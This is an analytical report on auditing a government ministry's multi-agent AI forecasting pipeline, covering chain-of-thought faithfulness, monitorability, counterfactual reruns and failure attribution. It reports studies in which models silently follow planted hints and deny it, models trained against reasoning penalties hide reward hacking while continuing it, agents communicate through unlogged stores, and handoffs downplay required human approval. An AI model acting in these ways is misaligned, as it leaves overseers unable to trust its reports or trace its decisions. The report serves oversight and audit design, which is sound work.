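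Nobody labelled a sample of these cases by hand, so neither method has been independently checked. The low rate for the earlier-answer hint is still a concern for analysis. ICD 203 requires analysts to explain how their products differ from earlier judgments, so the ministry's agents would presumably read its last assessment of the country. If that assessment influenced the new estimate, the agents might well not mention it in their reasoning.

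The reasoning does at least mention hints more often than the final answer does. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had given the hinted wrong answer. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of the reasoning texts contained such words, but none of its 819 answers did.

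These figures probably overstate how often the models acknowledged a hint in their reasoning, because the search terms included "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which are common in long passages on any subject. The contrast with the answers may also be less sinister than the paper's title suggests. The models were told to give one option, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning, including the parts about hints. Either way, anyone who kept only the answers would have lost most of the evidence.

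Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports a study of 11 models and 9,154 trials. Under ordinary instructions, the models' reasoning mentioned a planted hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. This rate can't be compared with Young's 69.7% because it includes trials in which the model ignored the hint. A model that notices a misleading hint, ignores it and gives the right answer has hidden nothing about why it chose that answer.

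Mehta's attempts to make models mention hints more often are more informative. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made almost no difference, and they mentioned the hint 21.8% of the time. Telling them to look for hints and report any they found raised the rate to 100%, or 85% to 90% in a follow-up with more kinds of hint. But this instruction also led models to report a hint in 68.2% of 220 trials that contained none. In another set of trials, it cut accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7%, and the models followed misleading hints more often.

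Mehta also asked each model afterwards whether it had noticed a hint and whether the hint had influenced it. In ordinary trials, 99.4% said they had noticed one, and Mehta concludes that the models had chosen not to mention it. The question itself may have prompted many of those replies. Mehta also reports 382 trials in which a model silently followed the hint, and lists 317 of them as denials in the follow-up. That conflicts with the 99.4% figure unless the models were admitting they had noticed the hint but denying that it had influenced them. If so, a committee that reopened the ministry's transcripts and asked the agents what had swayed them would get the least help with the cases it cared about most, those in which an agent had followed a hint without saying so.

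### The case for reading the reasoning anyway

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) accepts that nobody should take written reasoning at face value. But it argues that developers can monitor a model without a complete account of every decision, as long as the reasoning contains enough information about the behaviour they are looking for.

METR suggests treating a model's written reasoning more as a scratchpad for memory and planning than as an account of how the model thinks. If a task is too complicated for a model to do without writing things down, the important steps have to appear in the text. METR tested this with questions that models couldn't feasibly answer without a clue. METR's *June August 2025 Progress Report* says that when a model needed written reasoning to use the clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect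 that use.

This helps explain the poor results with planted hints. Copying "B" from a professor's opinion takes no reasoning, so the model can do it without writing about it. A plan to withhold certain documents from the other agents in a pipeline would probably take several steps of reasoning and leave more evidence in the text.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests misclassify incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A model computes in many parts at once, so any readable account of that computation must leave things out. When the two researchers applied other measures of faithfulness to reasoning that had failed a hint test, much of it passed, over half in some models. Models also mentioned hints far more often when they were allowed to reason at greater length.

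Barez and colleagues reply that hint tests may overstate the problem, but that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava show that an account can leave something out and still be accurate about the rest. But a parliamentary committee may care mostly about what was left out. If the ministry's agents described their three reasons accurately but omitted the slanted instruction, the committee would not learn about that instruction from their account.

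OpenAI has made the most systematic attempt to measure monitorability. Melody Guan and colleagues (2025) tested how well an automated monitor could infer a model's behaviour from its reasoning. Monitors that read the reasoning did better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and outputs, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Most of the models they tested were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Monitorability differed widely between model families, as Young notes, so a buyer needs results for the particular model it plans to use.

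### From planted hints to forecasts

The hint experiments are a poor guide to how often the ministry's agents would leave something out of their written reasoning. In a multiple-choice test, the researchers know which hint they planted and what the model answered with and without it. The committee has only a single run, so if the planning agent's phrase moved an estimate from 58% to 78%, the log would contain only the 78%.

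The hints are also crude. A search for "professor" or "unauthorized" finds many acknowledgements because a chemistry question would not otherwise mention professors or stolen answers. But in a question about a ban, "the growing risk of a ban" looks like ordinary background, so an agent could repeat it in its reasoning without treating it as an influence, and a reviewer could overlook it.

The tests are also less useful on newer models. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 used the clues in prompts much less often than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all, which leaves fewer cases for checking whether the written reasoning shows what influenced the answer. Subtler influences, such as a slanted instruction from another agent, may not have weakened.

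METR's argument applies better to some risks than to others. Weighing 60 documents is complicated, so the agents probably write out much of the reasoning behind their answer. A reviewer can check that reasoning for misread documents, double-counted sources and arguments that an agent considered and dropped. But a phrase can lead a model to say 78% instead of 58% without the model needing to write out any reasoning, so this kind of influence, which worries the committee most, is among the least likely to leave a trace in the text.

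Forecasts may also be harder than the test questions because they are uncertain by nature. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, found that models' reasoning was less faithful when the models were less certain of their answers. They used maths problems and questions that require combining several facts, so the result may not extend to forecasts. They also found only a weak and inconsistent link between faithfulness and giving the right answer. Even if the country had banned exports, that would not have shown that the agents' stated reasons were the real ones.

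The ministry therefore can't assume that a mention rate of 25% or 70% from one of these studies applies to its own pipeline. To measure its own rate, it would have to plant slanted phrases in the pipeline, rerun it on old questions and count how often the reasoning mentions a phrase that changed the estimate. The general finding that models often leave out things that influenced them still applies, and enough is known about these omissions to judge roughly how strongly a missing mention suggests that something had no influence.

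### What a clean trace is worth

Call the reasoning behind a judgment a clean trace if it doesn't mention some improper factor, such as a slanted instruction. Suppose the factor sways 20% of judgments, and that the reasoning mentions it in 30% of the judgments it sways. Suppose also that models never report the factor when it had no influence. Out of 1,000 judgments:

| | Reasoning admits the factor | Clean trace | Total |
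|---|---|---|---|
| Factor swayed the judgment | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Factor did not sway it | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Of the 940 clean traces, 140 belong to judgments that the factor swayed. A reviewer who reads a trace and finds no admission should therefore lower the estimated chance that the factor swayed the judgment from 20% to about 15%. An admission should raise it to 100%.

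The general formula is:

`P(swayed | clean) = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]`

Here `p` is the share of judgments that the factor sways, `m` is the share of those in which the reasoning admits it, and `f` is the share of unaffected judgments in which the reasoning wrongly blames it. With `p` fixed at 20%, other values give these results:

| Admitted when true (`m`) | Wrongly admitted (`f`) | Chance it was swayed, after a clean trace | Chance it was swayed, after an admission |
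|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 14.9% | 100% |
| 30% | 1% | 15.0% | 88% |
| 30% | 5% | 15.6% | 60% |
| 70% | 1% | 7.0% | 95% |
| 90% | 1% | 2.5% | 96% |
| 88% | 68% | 8.6% | 24% |

An admission is strong evidence only if false admissions are rare. They probably are in ordinary reasoning, since a model has little reason to invent a slanted instruction. The last row is an exception, based roughly on Mehta's results for models that were told to report hints, with every report counted as an admission of influence. In that row, an admission raises the chance of influence only from 20% to 24%. If the ministry ordered its agents to declare every improper influence, it would get many declarations and learn little from most of them.

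Several clean traces from the same model are not much better evidence than one. Suppose ten agents all received the planning agent's phrase, it swayed either all of them or none, and all ten traces are clean. If each trace had an independent 30% chance of revealing the influence, the chance that the phrase had swayed the agents would fall to 0.7%. But if all ten agents run on one model whose traces never reveal this kind of influence, the other nine traces add nothing.

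### Training agents to write tidy records

The value of a clean trace depends on how developers trained the model. For example, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score by exploiting the way its work is graded.

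Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during the run, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

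If the signs of hacking track the number of shortcuts, there were about 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Under the penalty, the number that the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention, which a reader would miss, rose from about 11 to 46.

In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the grading process, and the model mentioned its hacking at about the same rate throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the change. But the run was small and didn't produce a released model, so other models might change by more or less. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

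OpenAI had seen the same effect in a deliberate experiment. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. The model learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning but kept cheating.

An agency could easily make this mistake with good intentions. ICD 203's standards include clear arguments, explicit assumptions and independence from politics. A supplier might therefore train the ministry's agents by scoring their reasoning against those standards and marking down any mention of the minister's preferences. The agents could learn either to ignore those preferences or to follow them without mentioning them. Both would earn the same score, and the second may be easier to learn.

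A clean trace would be weaker evidence against improper influence at the end of the run than at the start. If a factor sways 20% of judgments, the formula and Google's two rates put the chance of improper influence after a clean trace at 2.7% at the start and 8.3% by the end. The traces would look better over the same period, so a manager who tracked the number of worrying passages would report an improvement.

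Instructions can tidy a model's reasoning, just as training can. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any other current model on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. Telling such a model to keep its reasoning professional might be enough to remove the passages that a reviewer most needs. An agency could also remove them unintentionally if it tried several sets of instructions and kept the one that drew the fewest complaints from reviewers.

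The ministry can avoid most of this by holding the finished assessment to ICD 203 and leaving the reasoning out of any scoring. An agent can write a neat summary of the methods for readers. The raw reasoning will contain false starts, repetition and sometimes embarrassing remarks, and the ministry has to accept that the committee may read them. Unscored reasoning may still be uninformative. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, models that learned to exploit hints almost never mentioned doing so.

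### When the provider supplies only a summary

The ministry may not have the raw reasoning. In *Raw chain-of-thought information disclosure vulnerability*, a post on Google's forum for AI developers, a developer complains that Google had replaced the raw reasoning of its Gemini models with a summary. The raw reasoning was available only as an encrypted "thought signature", which customers could store but not read. The developer suspected that Google wanted to make its models harder for competitors to copy. One complaint is weak evidence of what providers do in general, but the arrangement it describes would matter a lot to an auditor.

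A customer in that position receives a summary of the original text. The summary may be accurate, but the customer can't compare it with the original. It is also another handoff, with the same risk as the search agent's four-line extract. Short asides, such as "the planner thinks the risk is growing", are the most likely to disappear.

Suppose the raw reasoning would mention an improper factor in 30% of the judgments that factor affects, and the summary keeps half of those mentions. The committee would then see a mention in only 15% of the affected judgments. If it had put the chance of improper influence at 20%, a summary with no such mention would lower that estimate only to 17.5%, so the committee would learn little from reading it.

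A reviewer who has only summaries also can't search the original reasoning for an exact phrase from the planning agent's instructions, or insert a mistake into it to see whether the answer changes.

The ministry could use an open-weight model and store the full reasoning on its own servers, though the best of these models are some months behind the leading commercial ones. Otherwise, its contract with the provider should cover storage of and access to the reasoning. The contract could require the provider to keep the raw text for as long as the ministry keeps the assessment, and to release it to the committee or an agreed inspector on request. The ministry would store the encrypted version and include it in the hash chain, so an inspector with the key could confirm that the provider had released the original text. Without such a clause, the provider could delete the text or the key before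 the six months ended.

The ministry should label each passage in its log as raw reasoning or a provider's summary. The two can look alike, and a committee that mistook a summary for raw reasoning would give a clean trace even more undeserved credit.

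## Testing what a judgment depended on and where an error entered

The ministry's log also contains the texts that the agents passed to each other, which are stronger evidence than the reasons the agents gave. An analysis agent that writes "stocks are falling" may have reached its estimate some other way, because it has its whole prompt to work from. But the drafting agent never received the trade journal article, so anything it learned about the article during the run came from the search agent's four-line extract.

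### Why handoffs reveal more than private reasoning

Handoffs narrow down what could have influenced an agent. The search agent may have left out the unnamed official through carelessness or for lack of space. The drafting agent received the same four lines in either case, so the reason for the omission can't have affected the draft. If one agent had done the whole job, the article would have stayed in its prompt, and the same selection would have happened inside the model, where no log records it. Splitting the work among eight agents means the log records more of the steps that led to the draft.

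This holds only if the agents have no other way to communicate. Shared files or a shared memory would also be handoffs, so the log would have to include them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face used a message store outside their transcripts.

People must also be able to read what agents pass to each other, and some designs prevent this. *KVMARK* (2026) describes systems in which agents built on the same model pass on its internal state, the numbers it computed while reading, instead of text. This avoids losing detail in a summary and has improved accuracy on maths, common-sense and coding tests. But a committee could not read those numbers, so a ministry that expects questions should keep to text and accept some loss of accuracy.

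A written handoff can mention a finding but understate its importance. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), an agent must not send something until a person has approved it, but the handoff describes the approval as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. A reviewer who searched the log for "approval" would find the word and might conclude that nothing was wrong.

Doubts disappear in a similar way. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a later checker receives a polished answer without the uncertainty that should have prompted a closer look. Attaching a score only partly solves this. *LProp* (2026) points out that a score does not tell the next agent which alternatives were still open. If the ministry's reliability agent passed on only "60% reliable", the drafting agent could not know that the doubt was about a single unnamed official.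 *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a real forecasting pipeline in which the later stages gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found anything substantial.

A reviewer can at least find these losses by comparing each handoff with what the sender had received.

### What the handoffs leave out

The log shows what the drafting agent received, but not whether or how the agent used it. Suppose the analysis agents sent estimates of 80% and 45%, and the draft said 70%. The drafting agent may have weighed the two estimates, or it may have settled on 70% from the extracts alone. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) argues that neither good results nor agreement between agents shows that one used another's message. Someone has to change the message and check whether the draft's estimate changes.

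Agents built on one model can also share leanings that appear in no handoff. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten agents built on the same small model bet on questions with one right and one wrong answer. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, where 0 would mean that their errors were unrelated and 1 that they always failed on the same questions. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

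`effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)`

With `N` = 10 agents and a correlation `ρ` of 0.70, the group is equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents. Adding more barely helps, because the equivalent number cannot exceed `1/ρ`. Agents built on different models had a correlation of 0.40, which makes ten of them equivalent to about 2.2 independent agents. Giving agents distinct roles, such as sceptic, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44, so the ministry's opposing analysts probably help somewhat. The questions were about popular misconceptions, which may make the errors look more alike than they would on other subjects.

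In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a task closer to the ministry's work. The models gave probabilities for 568 forecasting questions whose answers were already known, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Part of that correlation comes from the measure, because the models are scored against the same outcomes and a surprising event makes all three wrong in the same direction, however sound their forecasts were. It is more worrying that all three overestimated the chance of "yes", by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points.

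Those models are old, and newer ones may be less biased. But a shared bias of this kind would raise every agent's estimate of the probability of a ban without being visible in any handoff. Switching one agent to another company's model might reveal the bias, unless that model shared it.

### How to run the counterfactual

In a counterfactual rerun, a reviewer runs the pipeline again with one input changed, to see whether the judgment changes. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, develops the method for AI agents in general. For the ministry it would go like this:

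1. Before starting, choose the input to test, the result to compare and the number of runs.
2. Freeze everything else, including the documents, search results, instructions, model versions and settings.
3. Run the unchanged pipeline many times. These runs are the baseline, because the original run was only one of many that the same inputs could have produced.
4. Remove or alter the chosen input and let every later agent work afresh.
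5. Run the altered version as many times as the baseline.
6. Compare the two sets of results and calculate how much of the difference could be chance.

The input the committee changes determines what the test can show. Deleting the trade-journal article from the stored search results tests the effect of everything that followed from finding it. Keeping the article but restoring "according to one unnamed official" to the extract tests only the effect of the search agent's omission. The committee can also change "the growing risk of a ban" to "the risk of a ban" in the planning agent's instructions. This would test whether the word "growing" influenced the judgment, which neither the log nor the written reasoning could settle.

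One of the methods surveyed in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) suits handoffs especially well. It keeps everything before one agent's message fixed, replaces that message with alternatives, and measures how the final result changes.

Replacing a document with an unrelated article of similar length is a fairer test of whether a judgment depended on it than deleting it, because a shorter prompt may change the answer by itself. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* similarly compares an agent's real message with one from a different task.

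A rerun is possible only if the software stored the exact text each agent had before each decision and the full result of every tool call. New searches would be a poor substitute because some pages will have vanished and others will include the news that no ban came. Even with stored results, an agent in a rerun may search for something that no agent searched for originally, and there will be no stored result to give it. The ministry can avoid this by restarting at the analysis stage with the original extracts, but it then learns nothing about the searches.

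Tests need to be repeated because a model's answers vary between runs. Shah notes that hosted models give different answers even with the randomness setting at zero, because the provider processes requests in batches of different sizes, which changes the rounding. Some leading models do not offer the setting. A model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed did give identical answers each time. That is useful for checking a log, but a reviewer would still need to run many seeds to learn how the system usually behaves.

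### Fifty runs with a source and fifty without

Suppose one of the ministry's 46 uncited documents is a newspaper column that calls a ban "only a matter of time". Both analysis agents received an extract from it. Their written reasoning never mentions the column, and neither does the assessment.

The committee has someone run the pipeline 50 times with the column and 50 times with an unrelated article in its place. The judgment is "likely" in 44 runs with the column and 20 without it, and lower in all the others. The difference is:

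`44/50 − 20/50 = 0.88 − 0.40 = 0.48`

The standard error measures how much this difference would vary if someone repeated the whole test:

`√(0.88 × 0.12/50 + 0.40 × 0.60/50) ≈ 0.083`

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 0.32 to 0.64. The difference is therefore hard to explain by chance, but its size is still quite uncertain.

One rerun would have told the committee very little. If it had removed the column once, there was a 40% chance that the judgment would have stayed "likely", which might have cleared the column. And if it had changed nothing, there was still a 12% chance of a different judgment. The interval narrows slowly as the number of runs rises:

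| Runs in each group | "Likely" with the column | "Likely" without it | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.86 |
| 50 | 44 | 20 | 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.64 |
| 200 | 176 | 80 | 0.48 | 0.40 to 0.56 |

A small test can also miss a real effect. If the judgment had been "likely" in 44 runs with the column and 43 without it, the interval would run from −0.11 to 0.15, so the column could still have raised the rate by as much as 15 points. A reviewer who wants to show that a source had no meaningful effect should decide beforehand how small an effect counts as negligible, then do enough runs to rule out anything larger.

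Testing many inputs creates the opposite danger of blaming one that had no effect. *CausalFlow* (2026) attributes a failure to a step if any one of several replacements for that step leads to success. That rule would produce false alarms in a pipeline as variable as the ministry's. A reviewer who made ten harmless edits and ran each once would have a 72% chance of seeing the judgment change at least once. Testing all 60 documents at the usual 95% standard would also flag about three of them even if none had any effect.

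The committee should compare the percentages as well as the words. "Likely" starts at 55%, so a small change in an estimate near that point can change the word. If estimates typically varied by 3.5 points between runs, a fall in the average from 59% to 54% would be enough to produce counts of 44 and 20. If they varied by 8 points, the same counts would imply a fall from about 64% to 53%.

### What to conclude when the reasoning is silent

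Before the rerun, the committee knew only that the agents had received the extract. It can now say that their written reasoning omitted something that mattered.

This doesn't show that the agents hid the column's influence. The experiments with planted hints suggest that a model may be unable to report what influenced it. The column may also have had an indirect effect, by leading the agents to give more weight to something they did mention, such as the coming election.

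The result also doesn't show that the column was a bad source, and its writer may know the mining ministry well. ICD 206 requires a citation when a judgment depends on a source, so leaving the column out of the endnotes would still be a fault under the US rules. The rerun was needed to show that the judgment depended on the column, which otherwise looked like any other discarded document.

The test describes what the pipeline usually does, but the committee also wants to know about the original run. Arithmetic gives a partial answer. Suppose there are 100 pairs of runs, and the two runs in each pair have the same chance events and differ only in whether the column is included. The judgment is "likely" in 88 of the runs with the column and 40 of the runs without it. Removing the column must therefore have lowered the judgment from "likely" in at least 48 pairs. It can't have done so in more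 than 60, because only 60 of the runs without the column have a lower judgment.

So between 48 and 60 of the 88 runs that returned "likely", or 55% to 68%, would not have done so without the column. The ministry's original run also returned "likely", and on these figures that result more likely than not depended on the column. But with only 50 runs in each group, the true share could be below half.

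### When several causes interact

Testing inputs one at a time can give misleading answers when they work together. Suppose the committee also neutralises the planning agent's phrase and finds these rates of "likely":

| | Phrase kept | Phrase neutralised |
|---|---|---|
| Column kept | 88% | 50% |
| Column removed | 40% | 36% |

Removing the column alone lowers the rate by 48 points, and neutralising the phrase alone lowers it by 38. These add up to 86 points, but making both changes lowers the rate by only 52. The two inputs strengthened each other, so adding the separate results counts their joint effect twice.

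The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the total among the inputs without double counting. It averages each input's effect over every possible order of removal. Removing the column first lowers the rate by 48 points, and removing it second lowers it by 14, for an average of 31. The phrase averages 21, and the two shares add up to 52. In an artificial case with two equally responsible steps, Shah's program gave them 0.44 and 0.45, which add up to nearly the correct total of 0.91.

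These shares depend on a rule for fair division. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) favours Shapley values because they reflect each agent's contribution and never shrink when its influence grows. Those are good reasons, but other rules exist, and *Agents that Matter* (2026) shows that subtle choices of this kind affect which agent appears to matter. The committee should ask for the full table of rates, because a share of 31 points doesn't show that the column had little effect without the phrase.

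The influence of inputs that duplicate each other is easier to miss. If five newspapers copied one story, removing any one copy might not change the judgment, and a reviewer could conclude that none of them mattered. Removing all the documents with a common origin together avoids this mistake.

It can also be hard to tell which stage settled the answer. Restarting from the planning agent also reruns every later agent, so even a harmless plan can seem to matter. Shah's solution is to restart from each step in turn and look for the last one from which the result still changes. If the estimate often comes out lower when the analysis agents are rerun, but the drafting agent nearly always writes "likely" once it has their 80% and 45%, then the analysis stage settled the judgment. Shah has confirmed the rule only on small artificial examples, so it is still unclear how well it works on long runs.

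### Finding the faulty agent from the log

Before using reruns, the ministry has to pick out a suspect step from the hundreds in its log. A person or a model can do this by reading the log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the main test of this skill, a benchmark called Who&When. It contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. For each log, the test is to name the agent and the step responsible for the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed.

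Three experts needed about 84 hours to label which agent caused the error in each log and at which step, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. When Zhang and colleagues gave models the same task, the best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step.

Newer models and methods do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked current models to find the error. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, instead built a method that maps how information moved between steps, traces errors along that map and picks out at most four candidates. A model then judges which correction would have rescued the task. These are the shares they got right:

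| | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Liao and colleagues' method, with GPT-4o | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |

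The models usually identify the agent that made the error, but they miss the step where it occurred in about half the short logs and most of the long ones. Small differences between the rows mean little. The three models' percentages on long logs are consistent with a sample of only 28, so Opus 4.8 leads Opus 5 on steps by a single log. The benchmark's long logs have up to 130 steps, and the ministry's log has several times as many.

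A model's internal activity may contain information about where an error entered that is missing from its answers. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of several small open models. For one of them, Qwen 7B, the classifier found the step where the error entered in 47.6% of short logs, compared with 14.3% for the best way of asking the model. An auditor could use this method only with access to the model's internals and a set of labelled failures to train the classifier on.

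Errors are easier to trace when the log records each agent's inputs as well as its outputs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failures with both. Using the full record, an AI agent that searched the logs identified the agent responsible in 65.9% of cases and the step where the error occurred in 30.3%. With outputs alone, the figures were about 54% and 17%. Letting it rerun parts of the task raised its accuracy on steps only to 33.3%. In these tests, it was given the correct answer to the original task, which a forecaster never has at the time. Without that answer, its accuracy on steps was 26.1% from the full record and 27.6% with reruns.

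People also disagree about where an error lies. Before discussing their answers, Chen and colleagues' annotators had agreement scores of 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that AI judges could also disagree about the cause of a failure when they had the same material and definitions.

Some of this disagreement is about responsibility. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the search agent made the decisive error when it dropped the unnamed official. Chen and colleagues blame a later agent if its job was to catch the mistake, so they would blame the reliability agent if it should have checked the extract against the article. The log would be the same under both definitions, so the ministry needs to decide in advance which agent must check what.

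A shared vocabulary for failures makes such decisions easier. The best-known one is MAST, a taxonomy that Mert Cemri and colleagues built in 2025 from more than 1,600 annotated logs. Its three main groups are faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents and inadequate checking of results. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* places the forecasting pipeline whose later stages never checked the evidence in the last group. In another of the paper's cases, criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view, which counts as misalignment between agents. A ministry could learn a lot from sorting a year's faulty assessments this way, even if some of the labels were wrong.

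The benchmark tasks have right answers, so a wrong answer proves that something failed. The ministry can't infer a failure just because a ban that had a 70% chance didn't happen, so the committee must identify a fault, such as the missing attribution, before asking where it entered.

Given these error rates, a model's verdict should count as a lead. The committee can have a model list several suspect steps, have a person read them and then use reruns to test the ones that matter. If a run succeeds after a step is corrected, that supports the view that the step lay on a path to the failure, but it doesn't show that the step was the only cause. *TrajAudit* (2026), a study of coding agents, notes this limit in its own test, in which annotators corrected the steps they had blamed in 30 failed runs and let the agents continue.

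### Recovering authorship from the final text

Sometimes the log is missing, for example because a minister's office may have pasted a few paragraphs into an email, or another agency may refuse to release its records. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to work out from the text alone which agent wrote which passage.

Each agent has a secret key. When a model writes, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software shifts those probabilities slightly in a pattern that depends on the agent's key and the preceding words. Readers don't notice the shift, but an auditor who holds all the keys can slide a window of 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words, along the finished text and score how well each key's pattern fits. A lasting change in the best-fitting key marks where one agent's text ends and another's begins.

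In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Two existing watermarking methods, adapted to the same task, reached 74% to 84%, and language models given unmarked text reached at most 32%. The hidden pattern made no clear difference to the agents' scores on arithmetic and school maths problems. All the text came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, so the results may differ for larger ones.

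The method assumes that every agent uses its key honestly and that a trusted auditor has the full register of keys. It doesn't protect against an agent or official who forges or removes the pattern. The ministry would also need control over how its models choose words, which it would have with an open-weight model but might not get from a commercial provider.

Rewriting is a bigger obstacle for analysis. When Nian and colleagues translated text into Chinese and back, accuracy fell by about five points, and heavier rewriting weakens the pattern further. In the ministry's pipeline, the drafting agent puts the search agents' findings into its own words, so the text would carry the drafting agent's pattern even where a search agent had introduced the mistake. If the editing agent then rewrote the whole assessment, the auditor would find only the editing agent's pattern. A single sentence, such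 as the one about the export order, is also much shorter than the window.

The method could still reveal that a paragraph came from a different agent than the ministry said. But it shows only which agent worded a passage, so the committee would need the handoffs to find out where the claim in it came from.

### Cost, retired models and sound judgments

The committee can keep costs manageable by choosing its tests carefully. Suppose one full run costs $20 in model fees. The test of the column would take 100 runs and cost $2,000, which is small compared with the price of a mineral stockpile. Testing each of the 60 documents separately would take 3,050 runs and cost $61,000. The committee could instead remove the documents in six groups of ten, which would take 350 runs and cost $7,000, and then look more closely at any group whose removal changed the judgment. Restarting at the analysis stage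 would reduce the cost further.

Timing is a more serious problem. By the time the forecast fails, the supplier may have withdrawn the model version that the ministry used. A rerun on its successor would test a different system, and the successor may also have learned from its training data that no ban came. Spiro had this problem when testing models on old questions. On 27% of them, all three models were so confident and accurate that they had probably seen the answer.

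The ministry could keep an open-weight model on its own servers, or require its supplier to preserve the model version it uses for a set period. The easiest protection is to run a few tests before releasing an important assessment. The ministry could test the planning agent's instructions and the sources that seem to matter most, then store the results with the log. The approving analyst would then have the results while there was still time to change the text. These tests wouldn't help with a source that nobody suspected, such as the column.

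Reruns measure how sensitive a judgment is to a piece of evidence, but no amount of computing can show whether it should be that sensitive. A good judgment ought to be sensitive to good evidence. If removing the foreign government's official gazette cut the rate of "likely" from 88% to 40%, the analysis would be working as it should. If removing it changed nothing, the other evidence might have been strong, or the agents might have ignored their best source. To decide whether the ministry's 70% should have depended on a newspaper column, somebody has to read the column and find out what its writer knew.

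## Reviewing the record and scoring the judgment

A newspaper column takes a few minutes to read, but the ministry's whole log for a single two-page assessment would take sixty hours, or eight working days. If the analysis unit issued 100 such assessments a year, reading every log once would occupy nearly four people full-time, not counting the time needed to check sources.

### How much of the log anyone can check

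A program can recalculate the hashes at every step, look for requests without results and confirm that each citation points to a document the agents retrieved. Even a plain text search can find serious faults that people miss. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched all 184 logs in the Who&When benchmark for one kind of crash. In 25 of the 58 logs from a hand-built system, the model provider's content filter had stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding software had then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The benchmark's human labellers had blamed a different agent for 21 of those 25 failures.

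A text search can't tell whether a four-line extract is a fair summary of an article. Someone has to compare the two, and with limited time that person can only take a sample. Suppose 5 of the ministry's 240 model calls are faulty and a reviewer examines 24 calls chosen at random. The chance that the sample misses all five is:

`216/240 × 215/239 × 214/238 × 213/237 × 212/236 ≈ 0.59`

The reviewer therefore has a 41% chance of examining at least one faulty call. To raise that to 95%, the reviewer would have to examine 108 calls, almost half the run. If only one call was faulty, such as the one in which the search agent dropped the unnamed official, a sample of 24 would include it one time in ten.

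The reviewer can do better by looking where faults are most likely. Hirsch and colleagues found far more mistakes where agents combined several texts than where they summarised one. Wang and colleagues found that faults tend to enter early, at a median of 18% of the way through a run, which in the ministry's case would be around the 43rd call. Suppose the reviewer marks 40 calls as risky, including the planning agent's instructions, the source ratings and every step that merges several extracts. The value of this list depends on whether the faults are really there:

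| How the reviewer picks 24 calls | Chance of examining a faulty call if 4 of the 5 are on the risky list | Chance if none is on the list |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 240 | 41% | 41% |
| All from the risky list | 98% | 0% |
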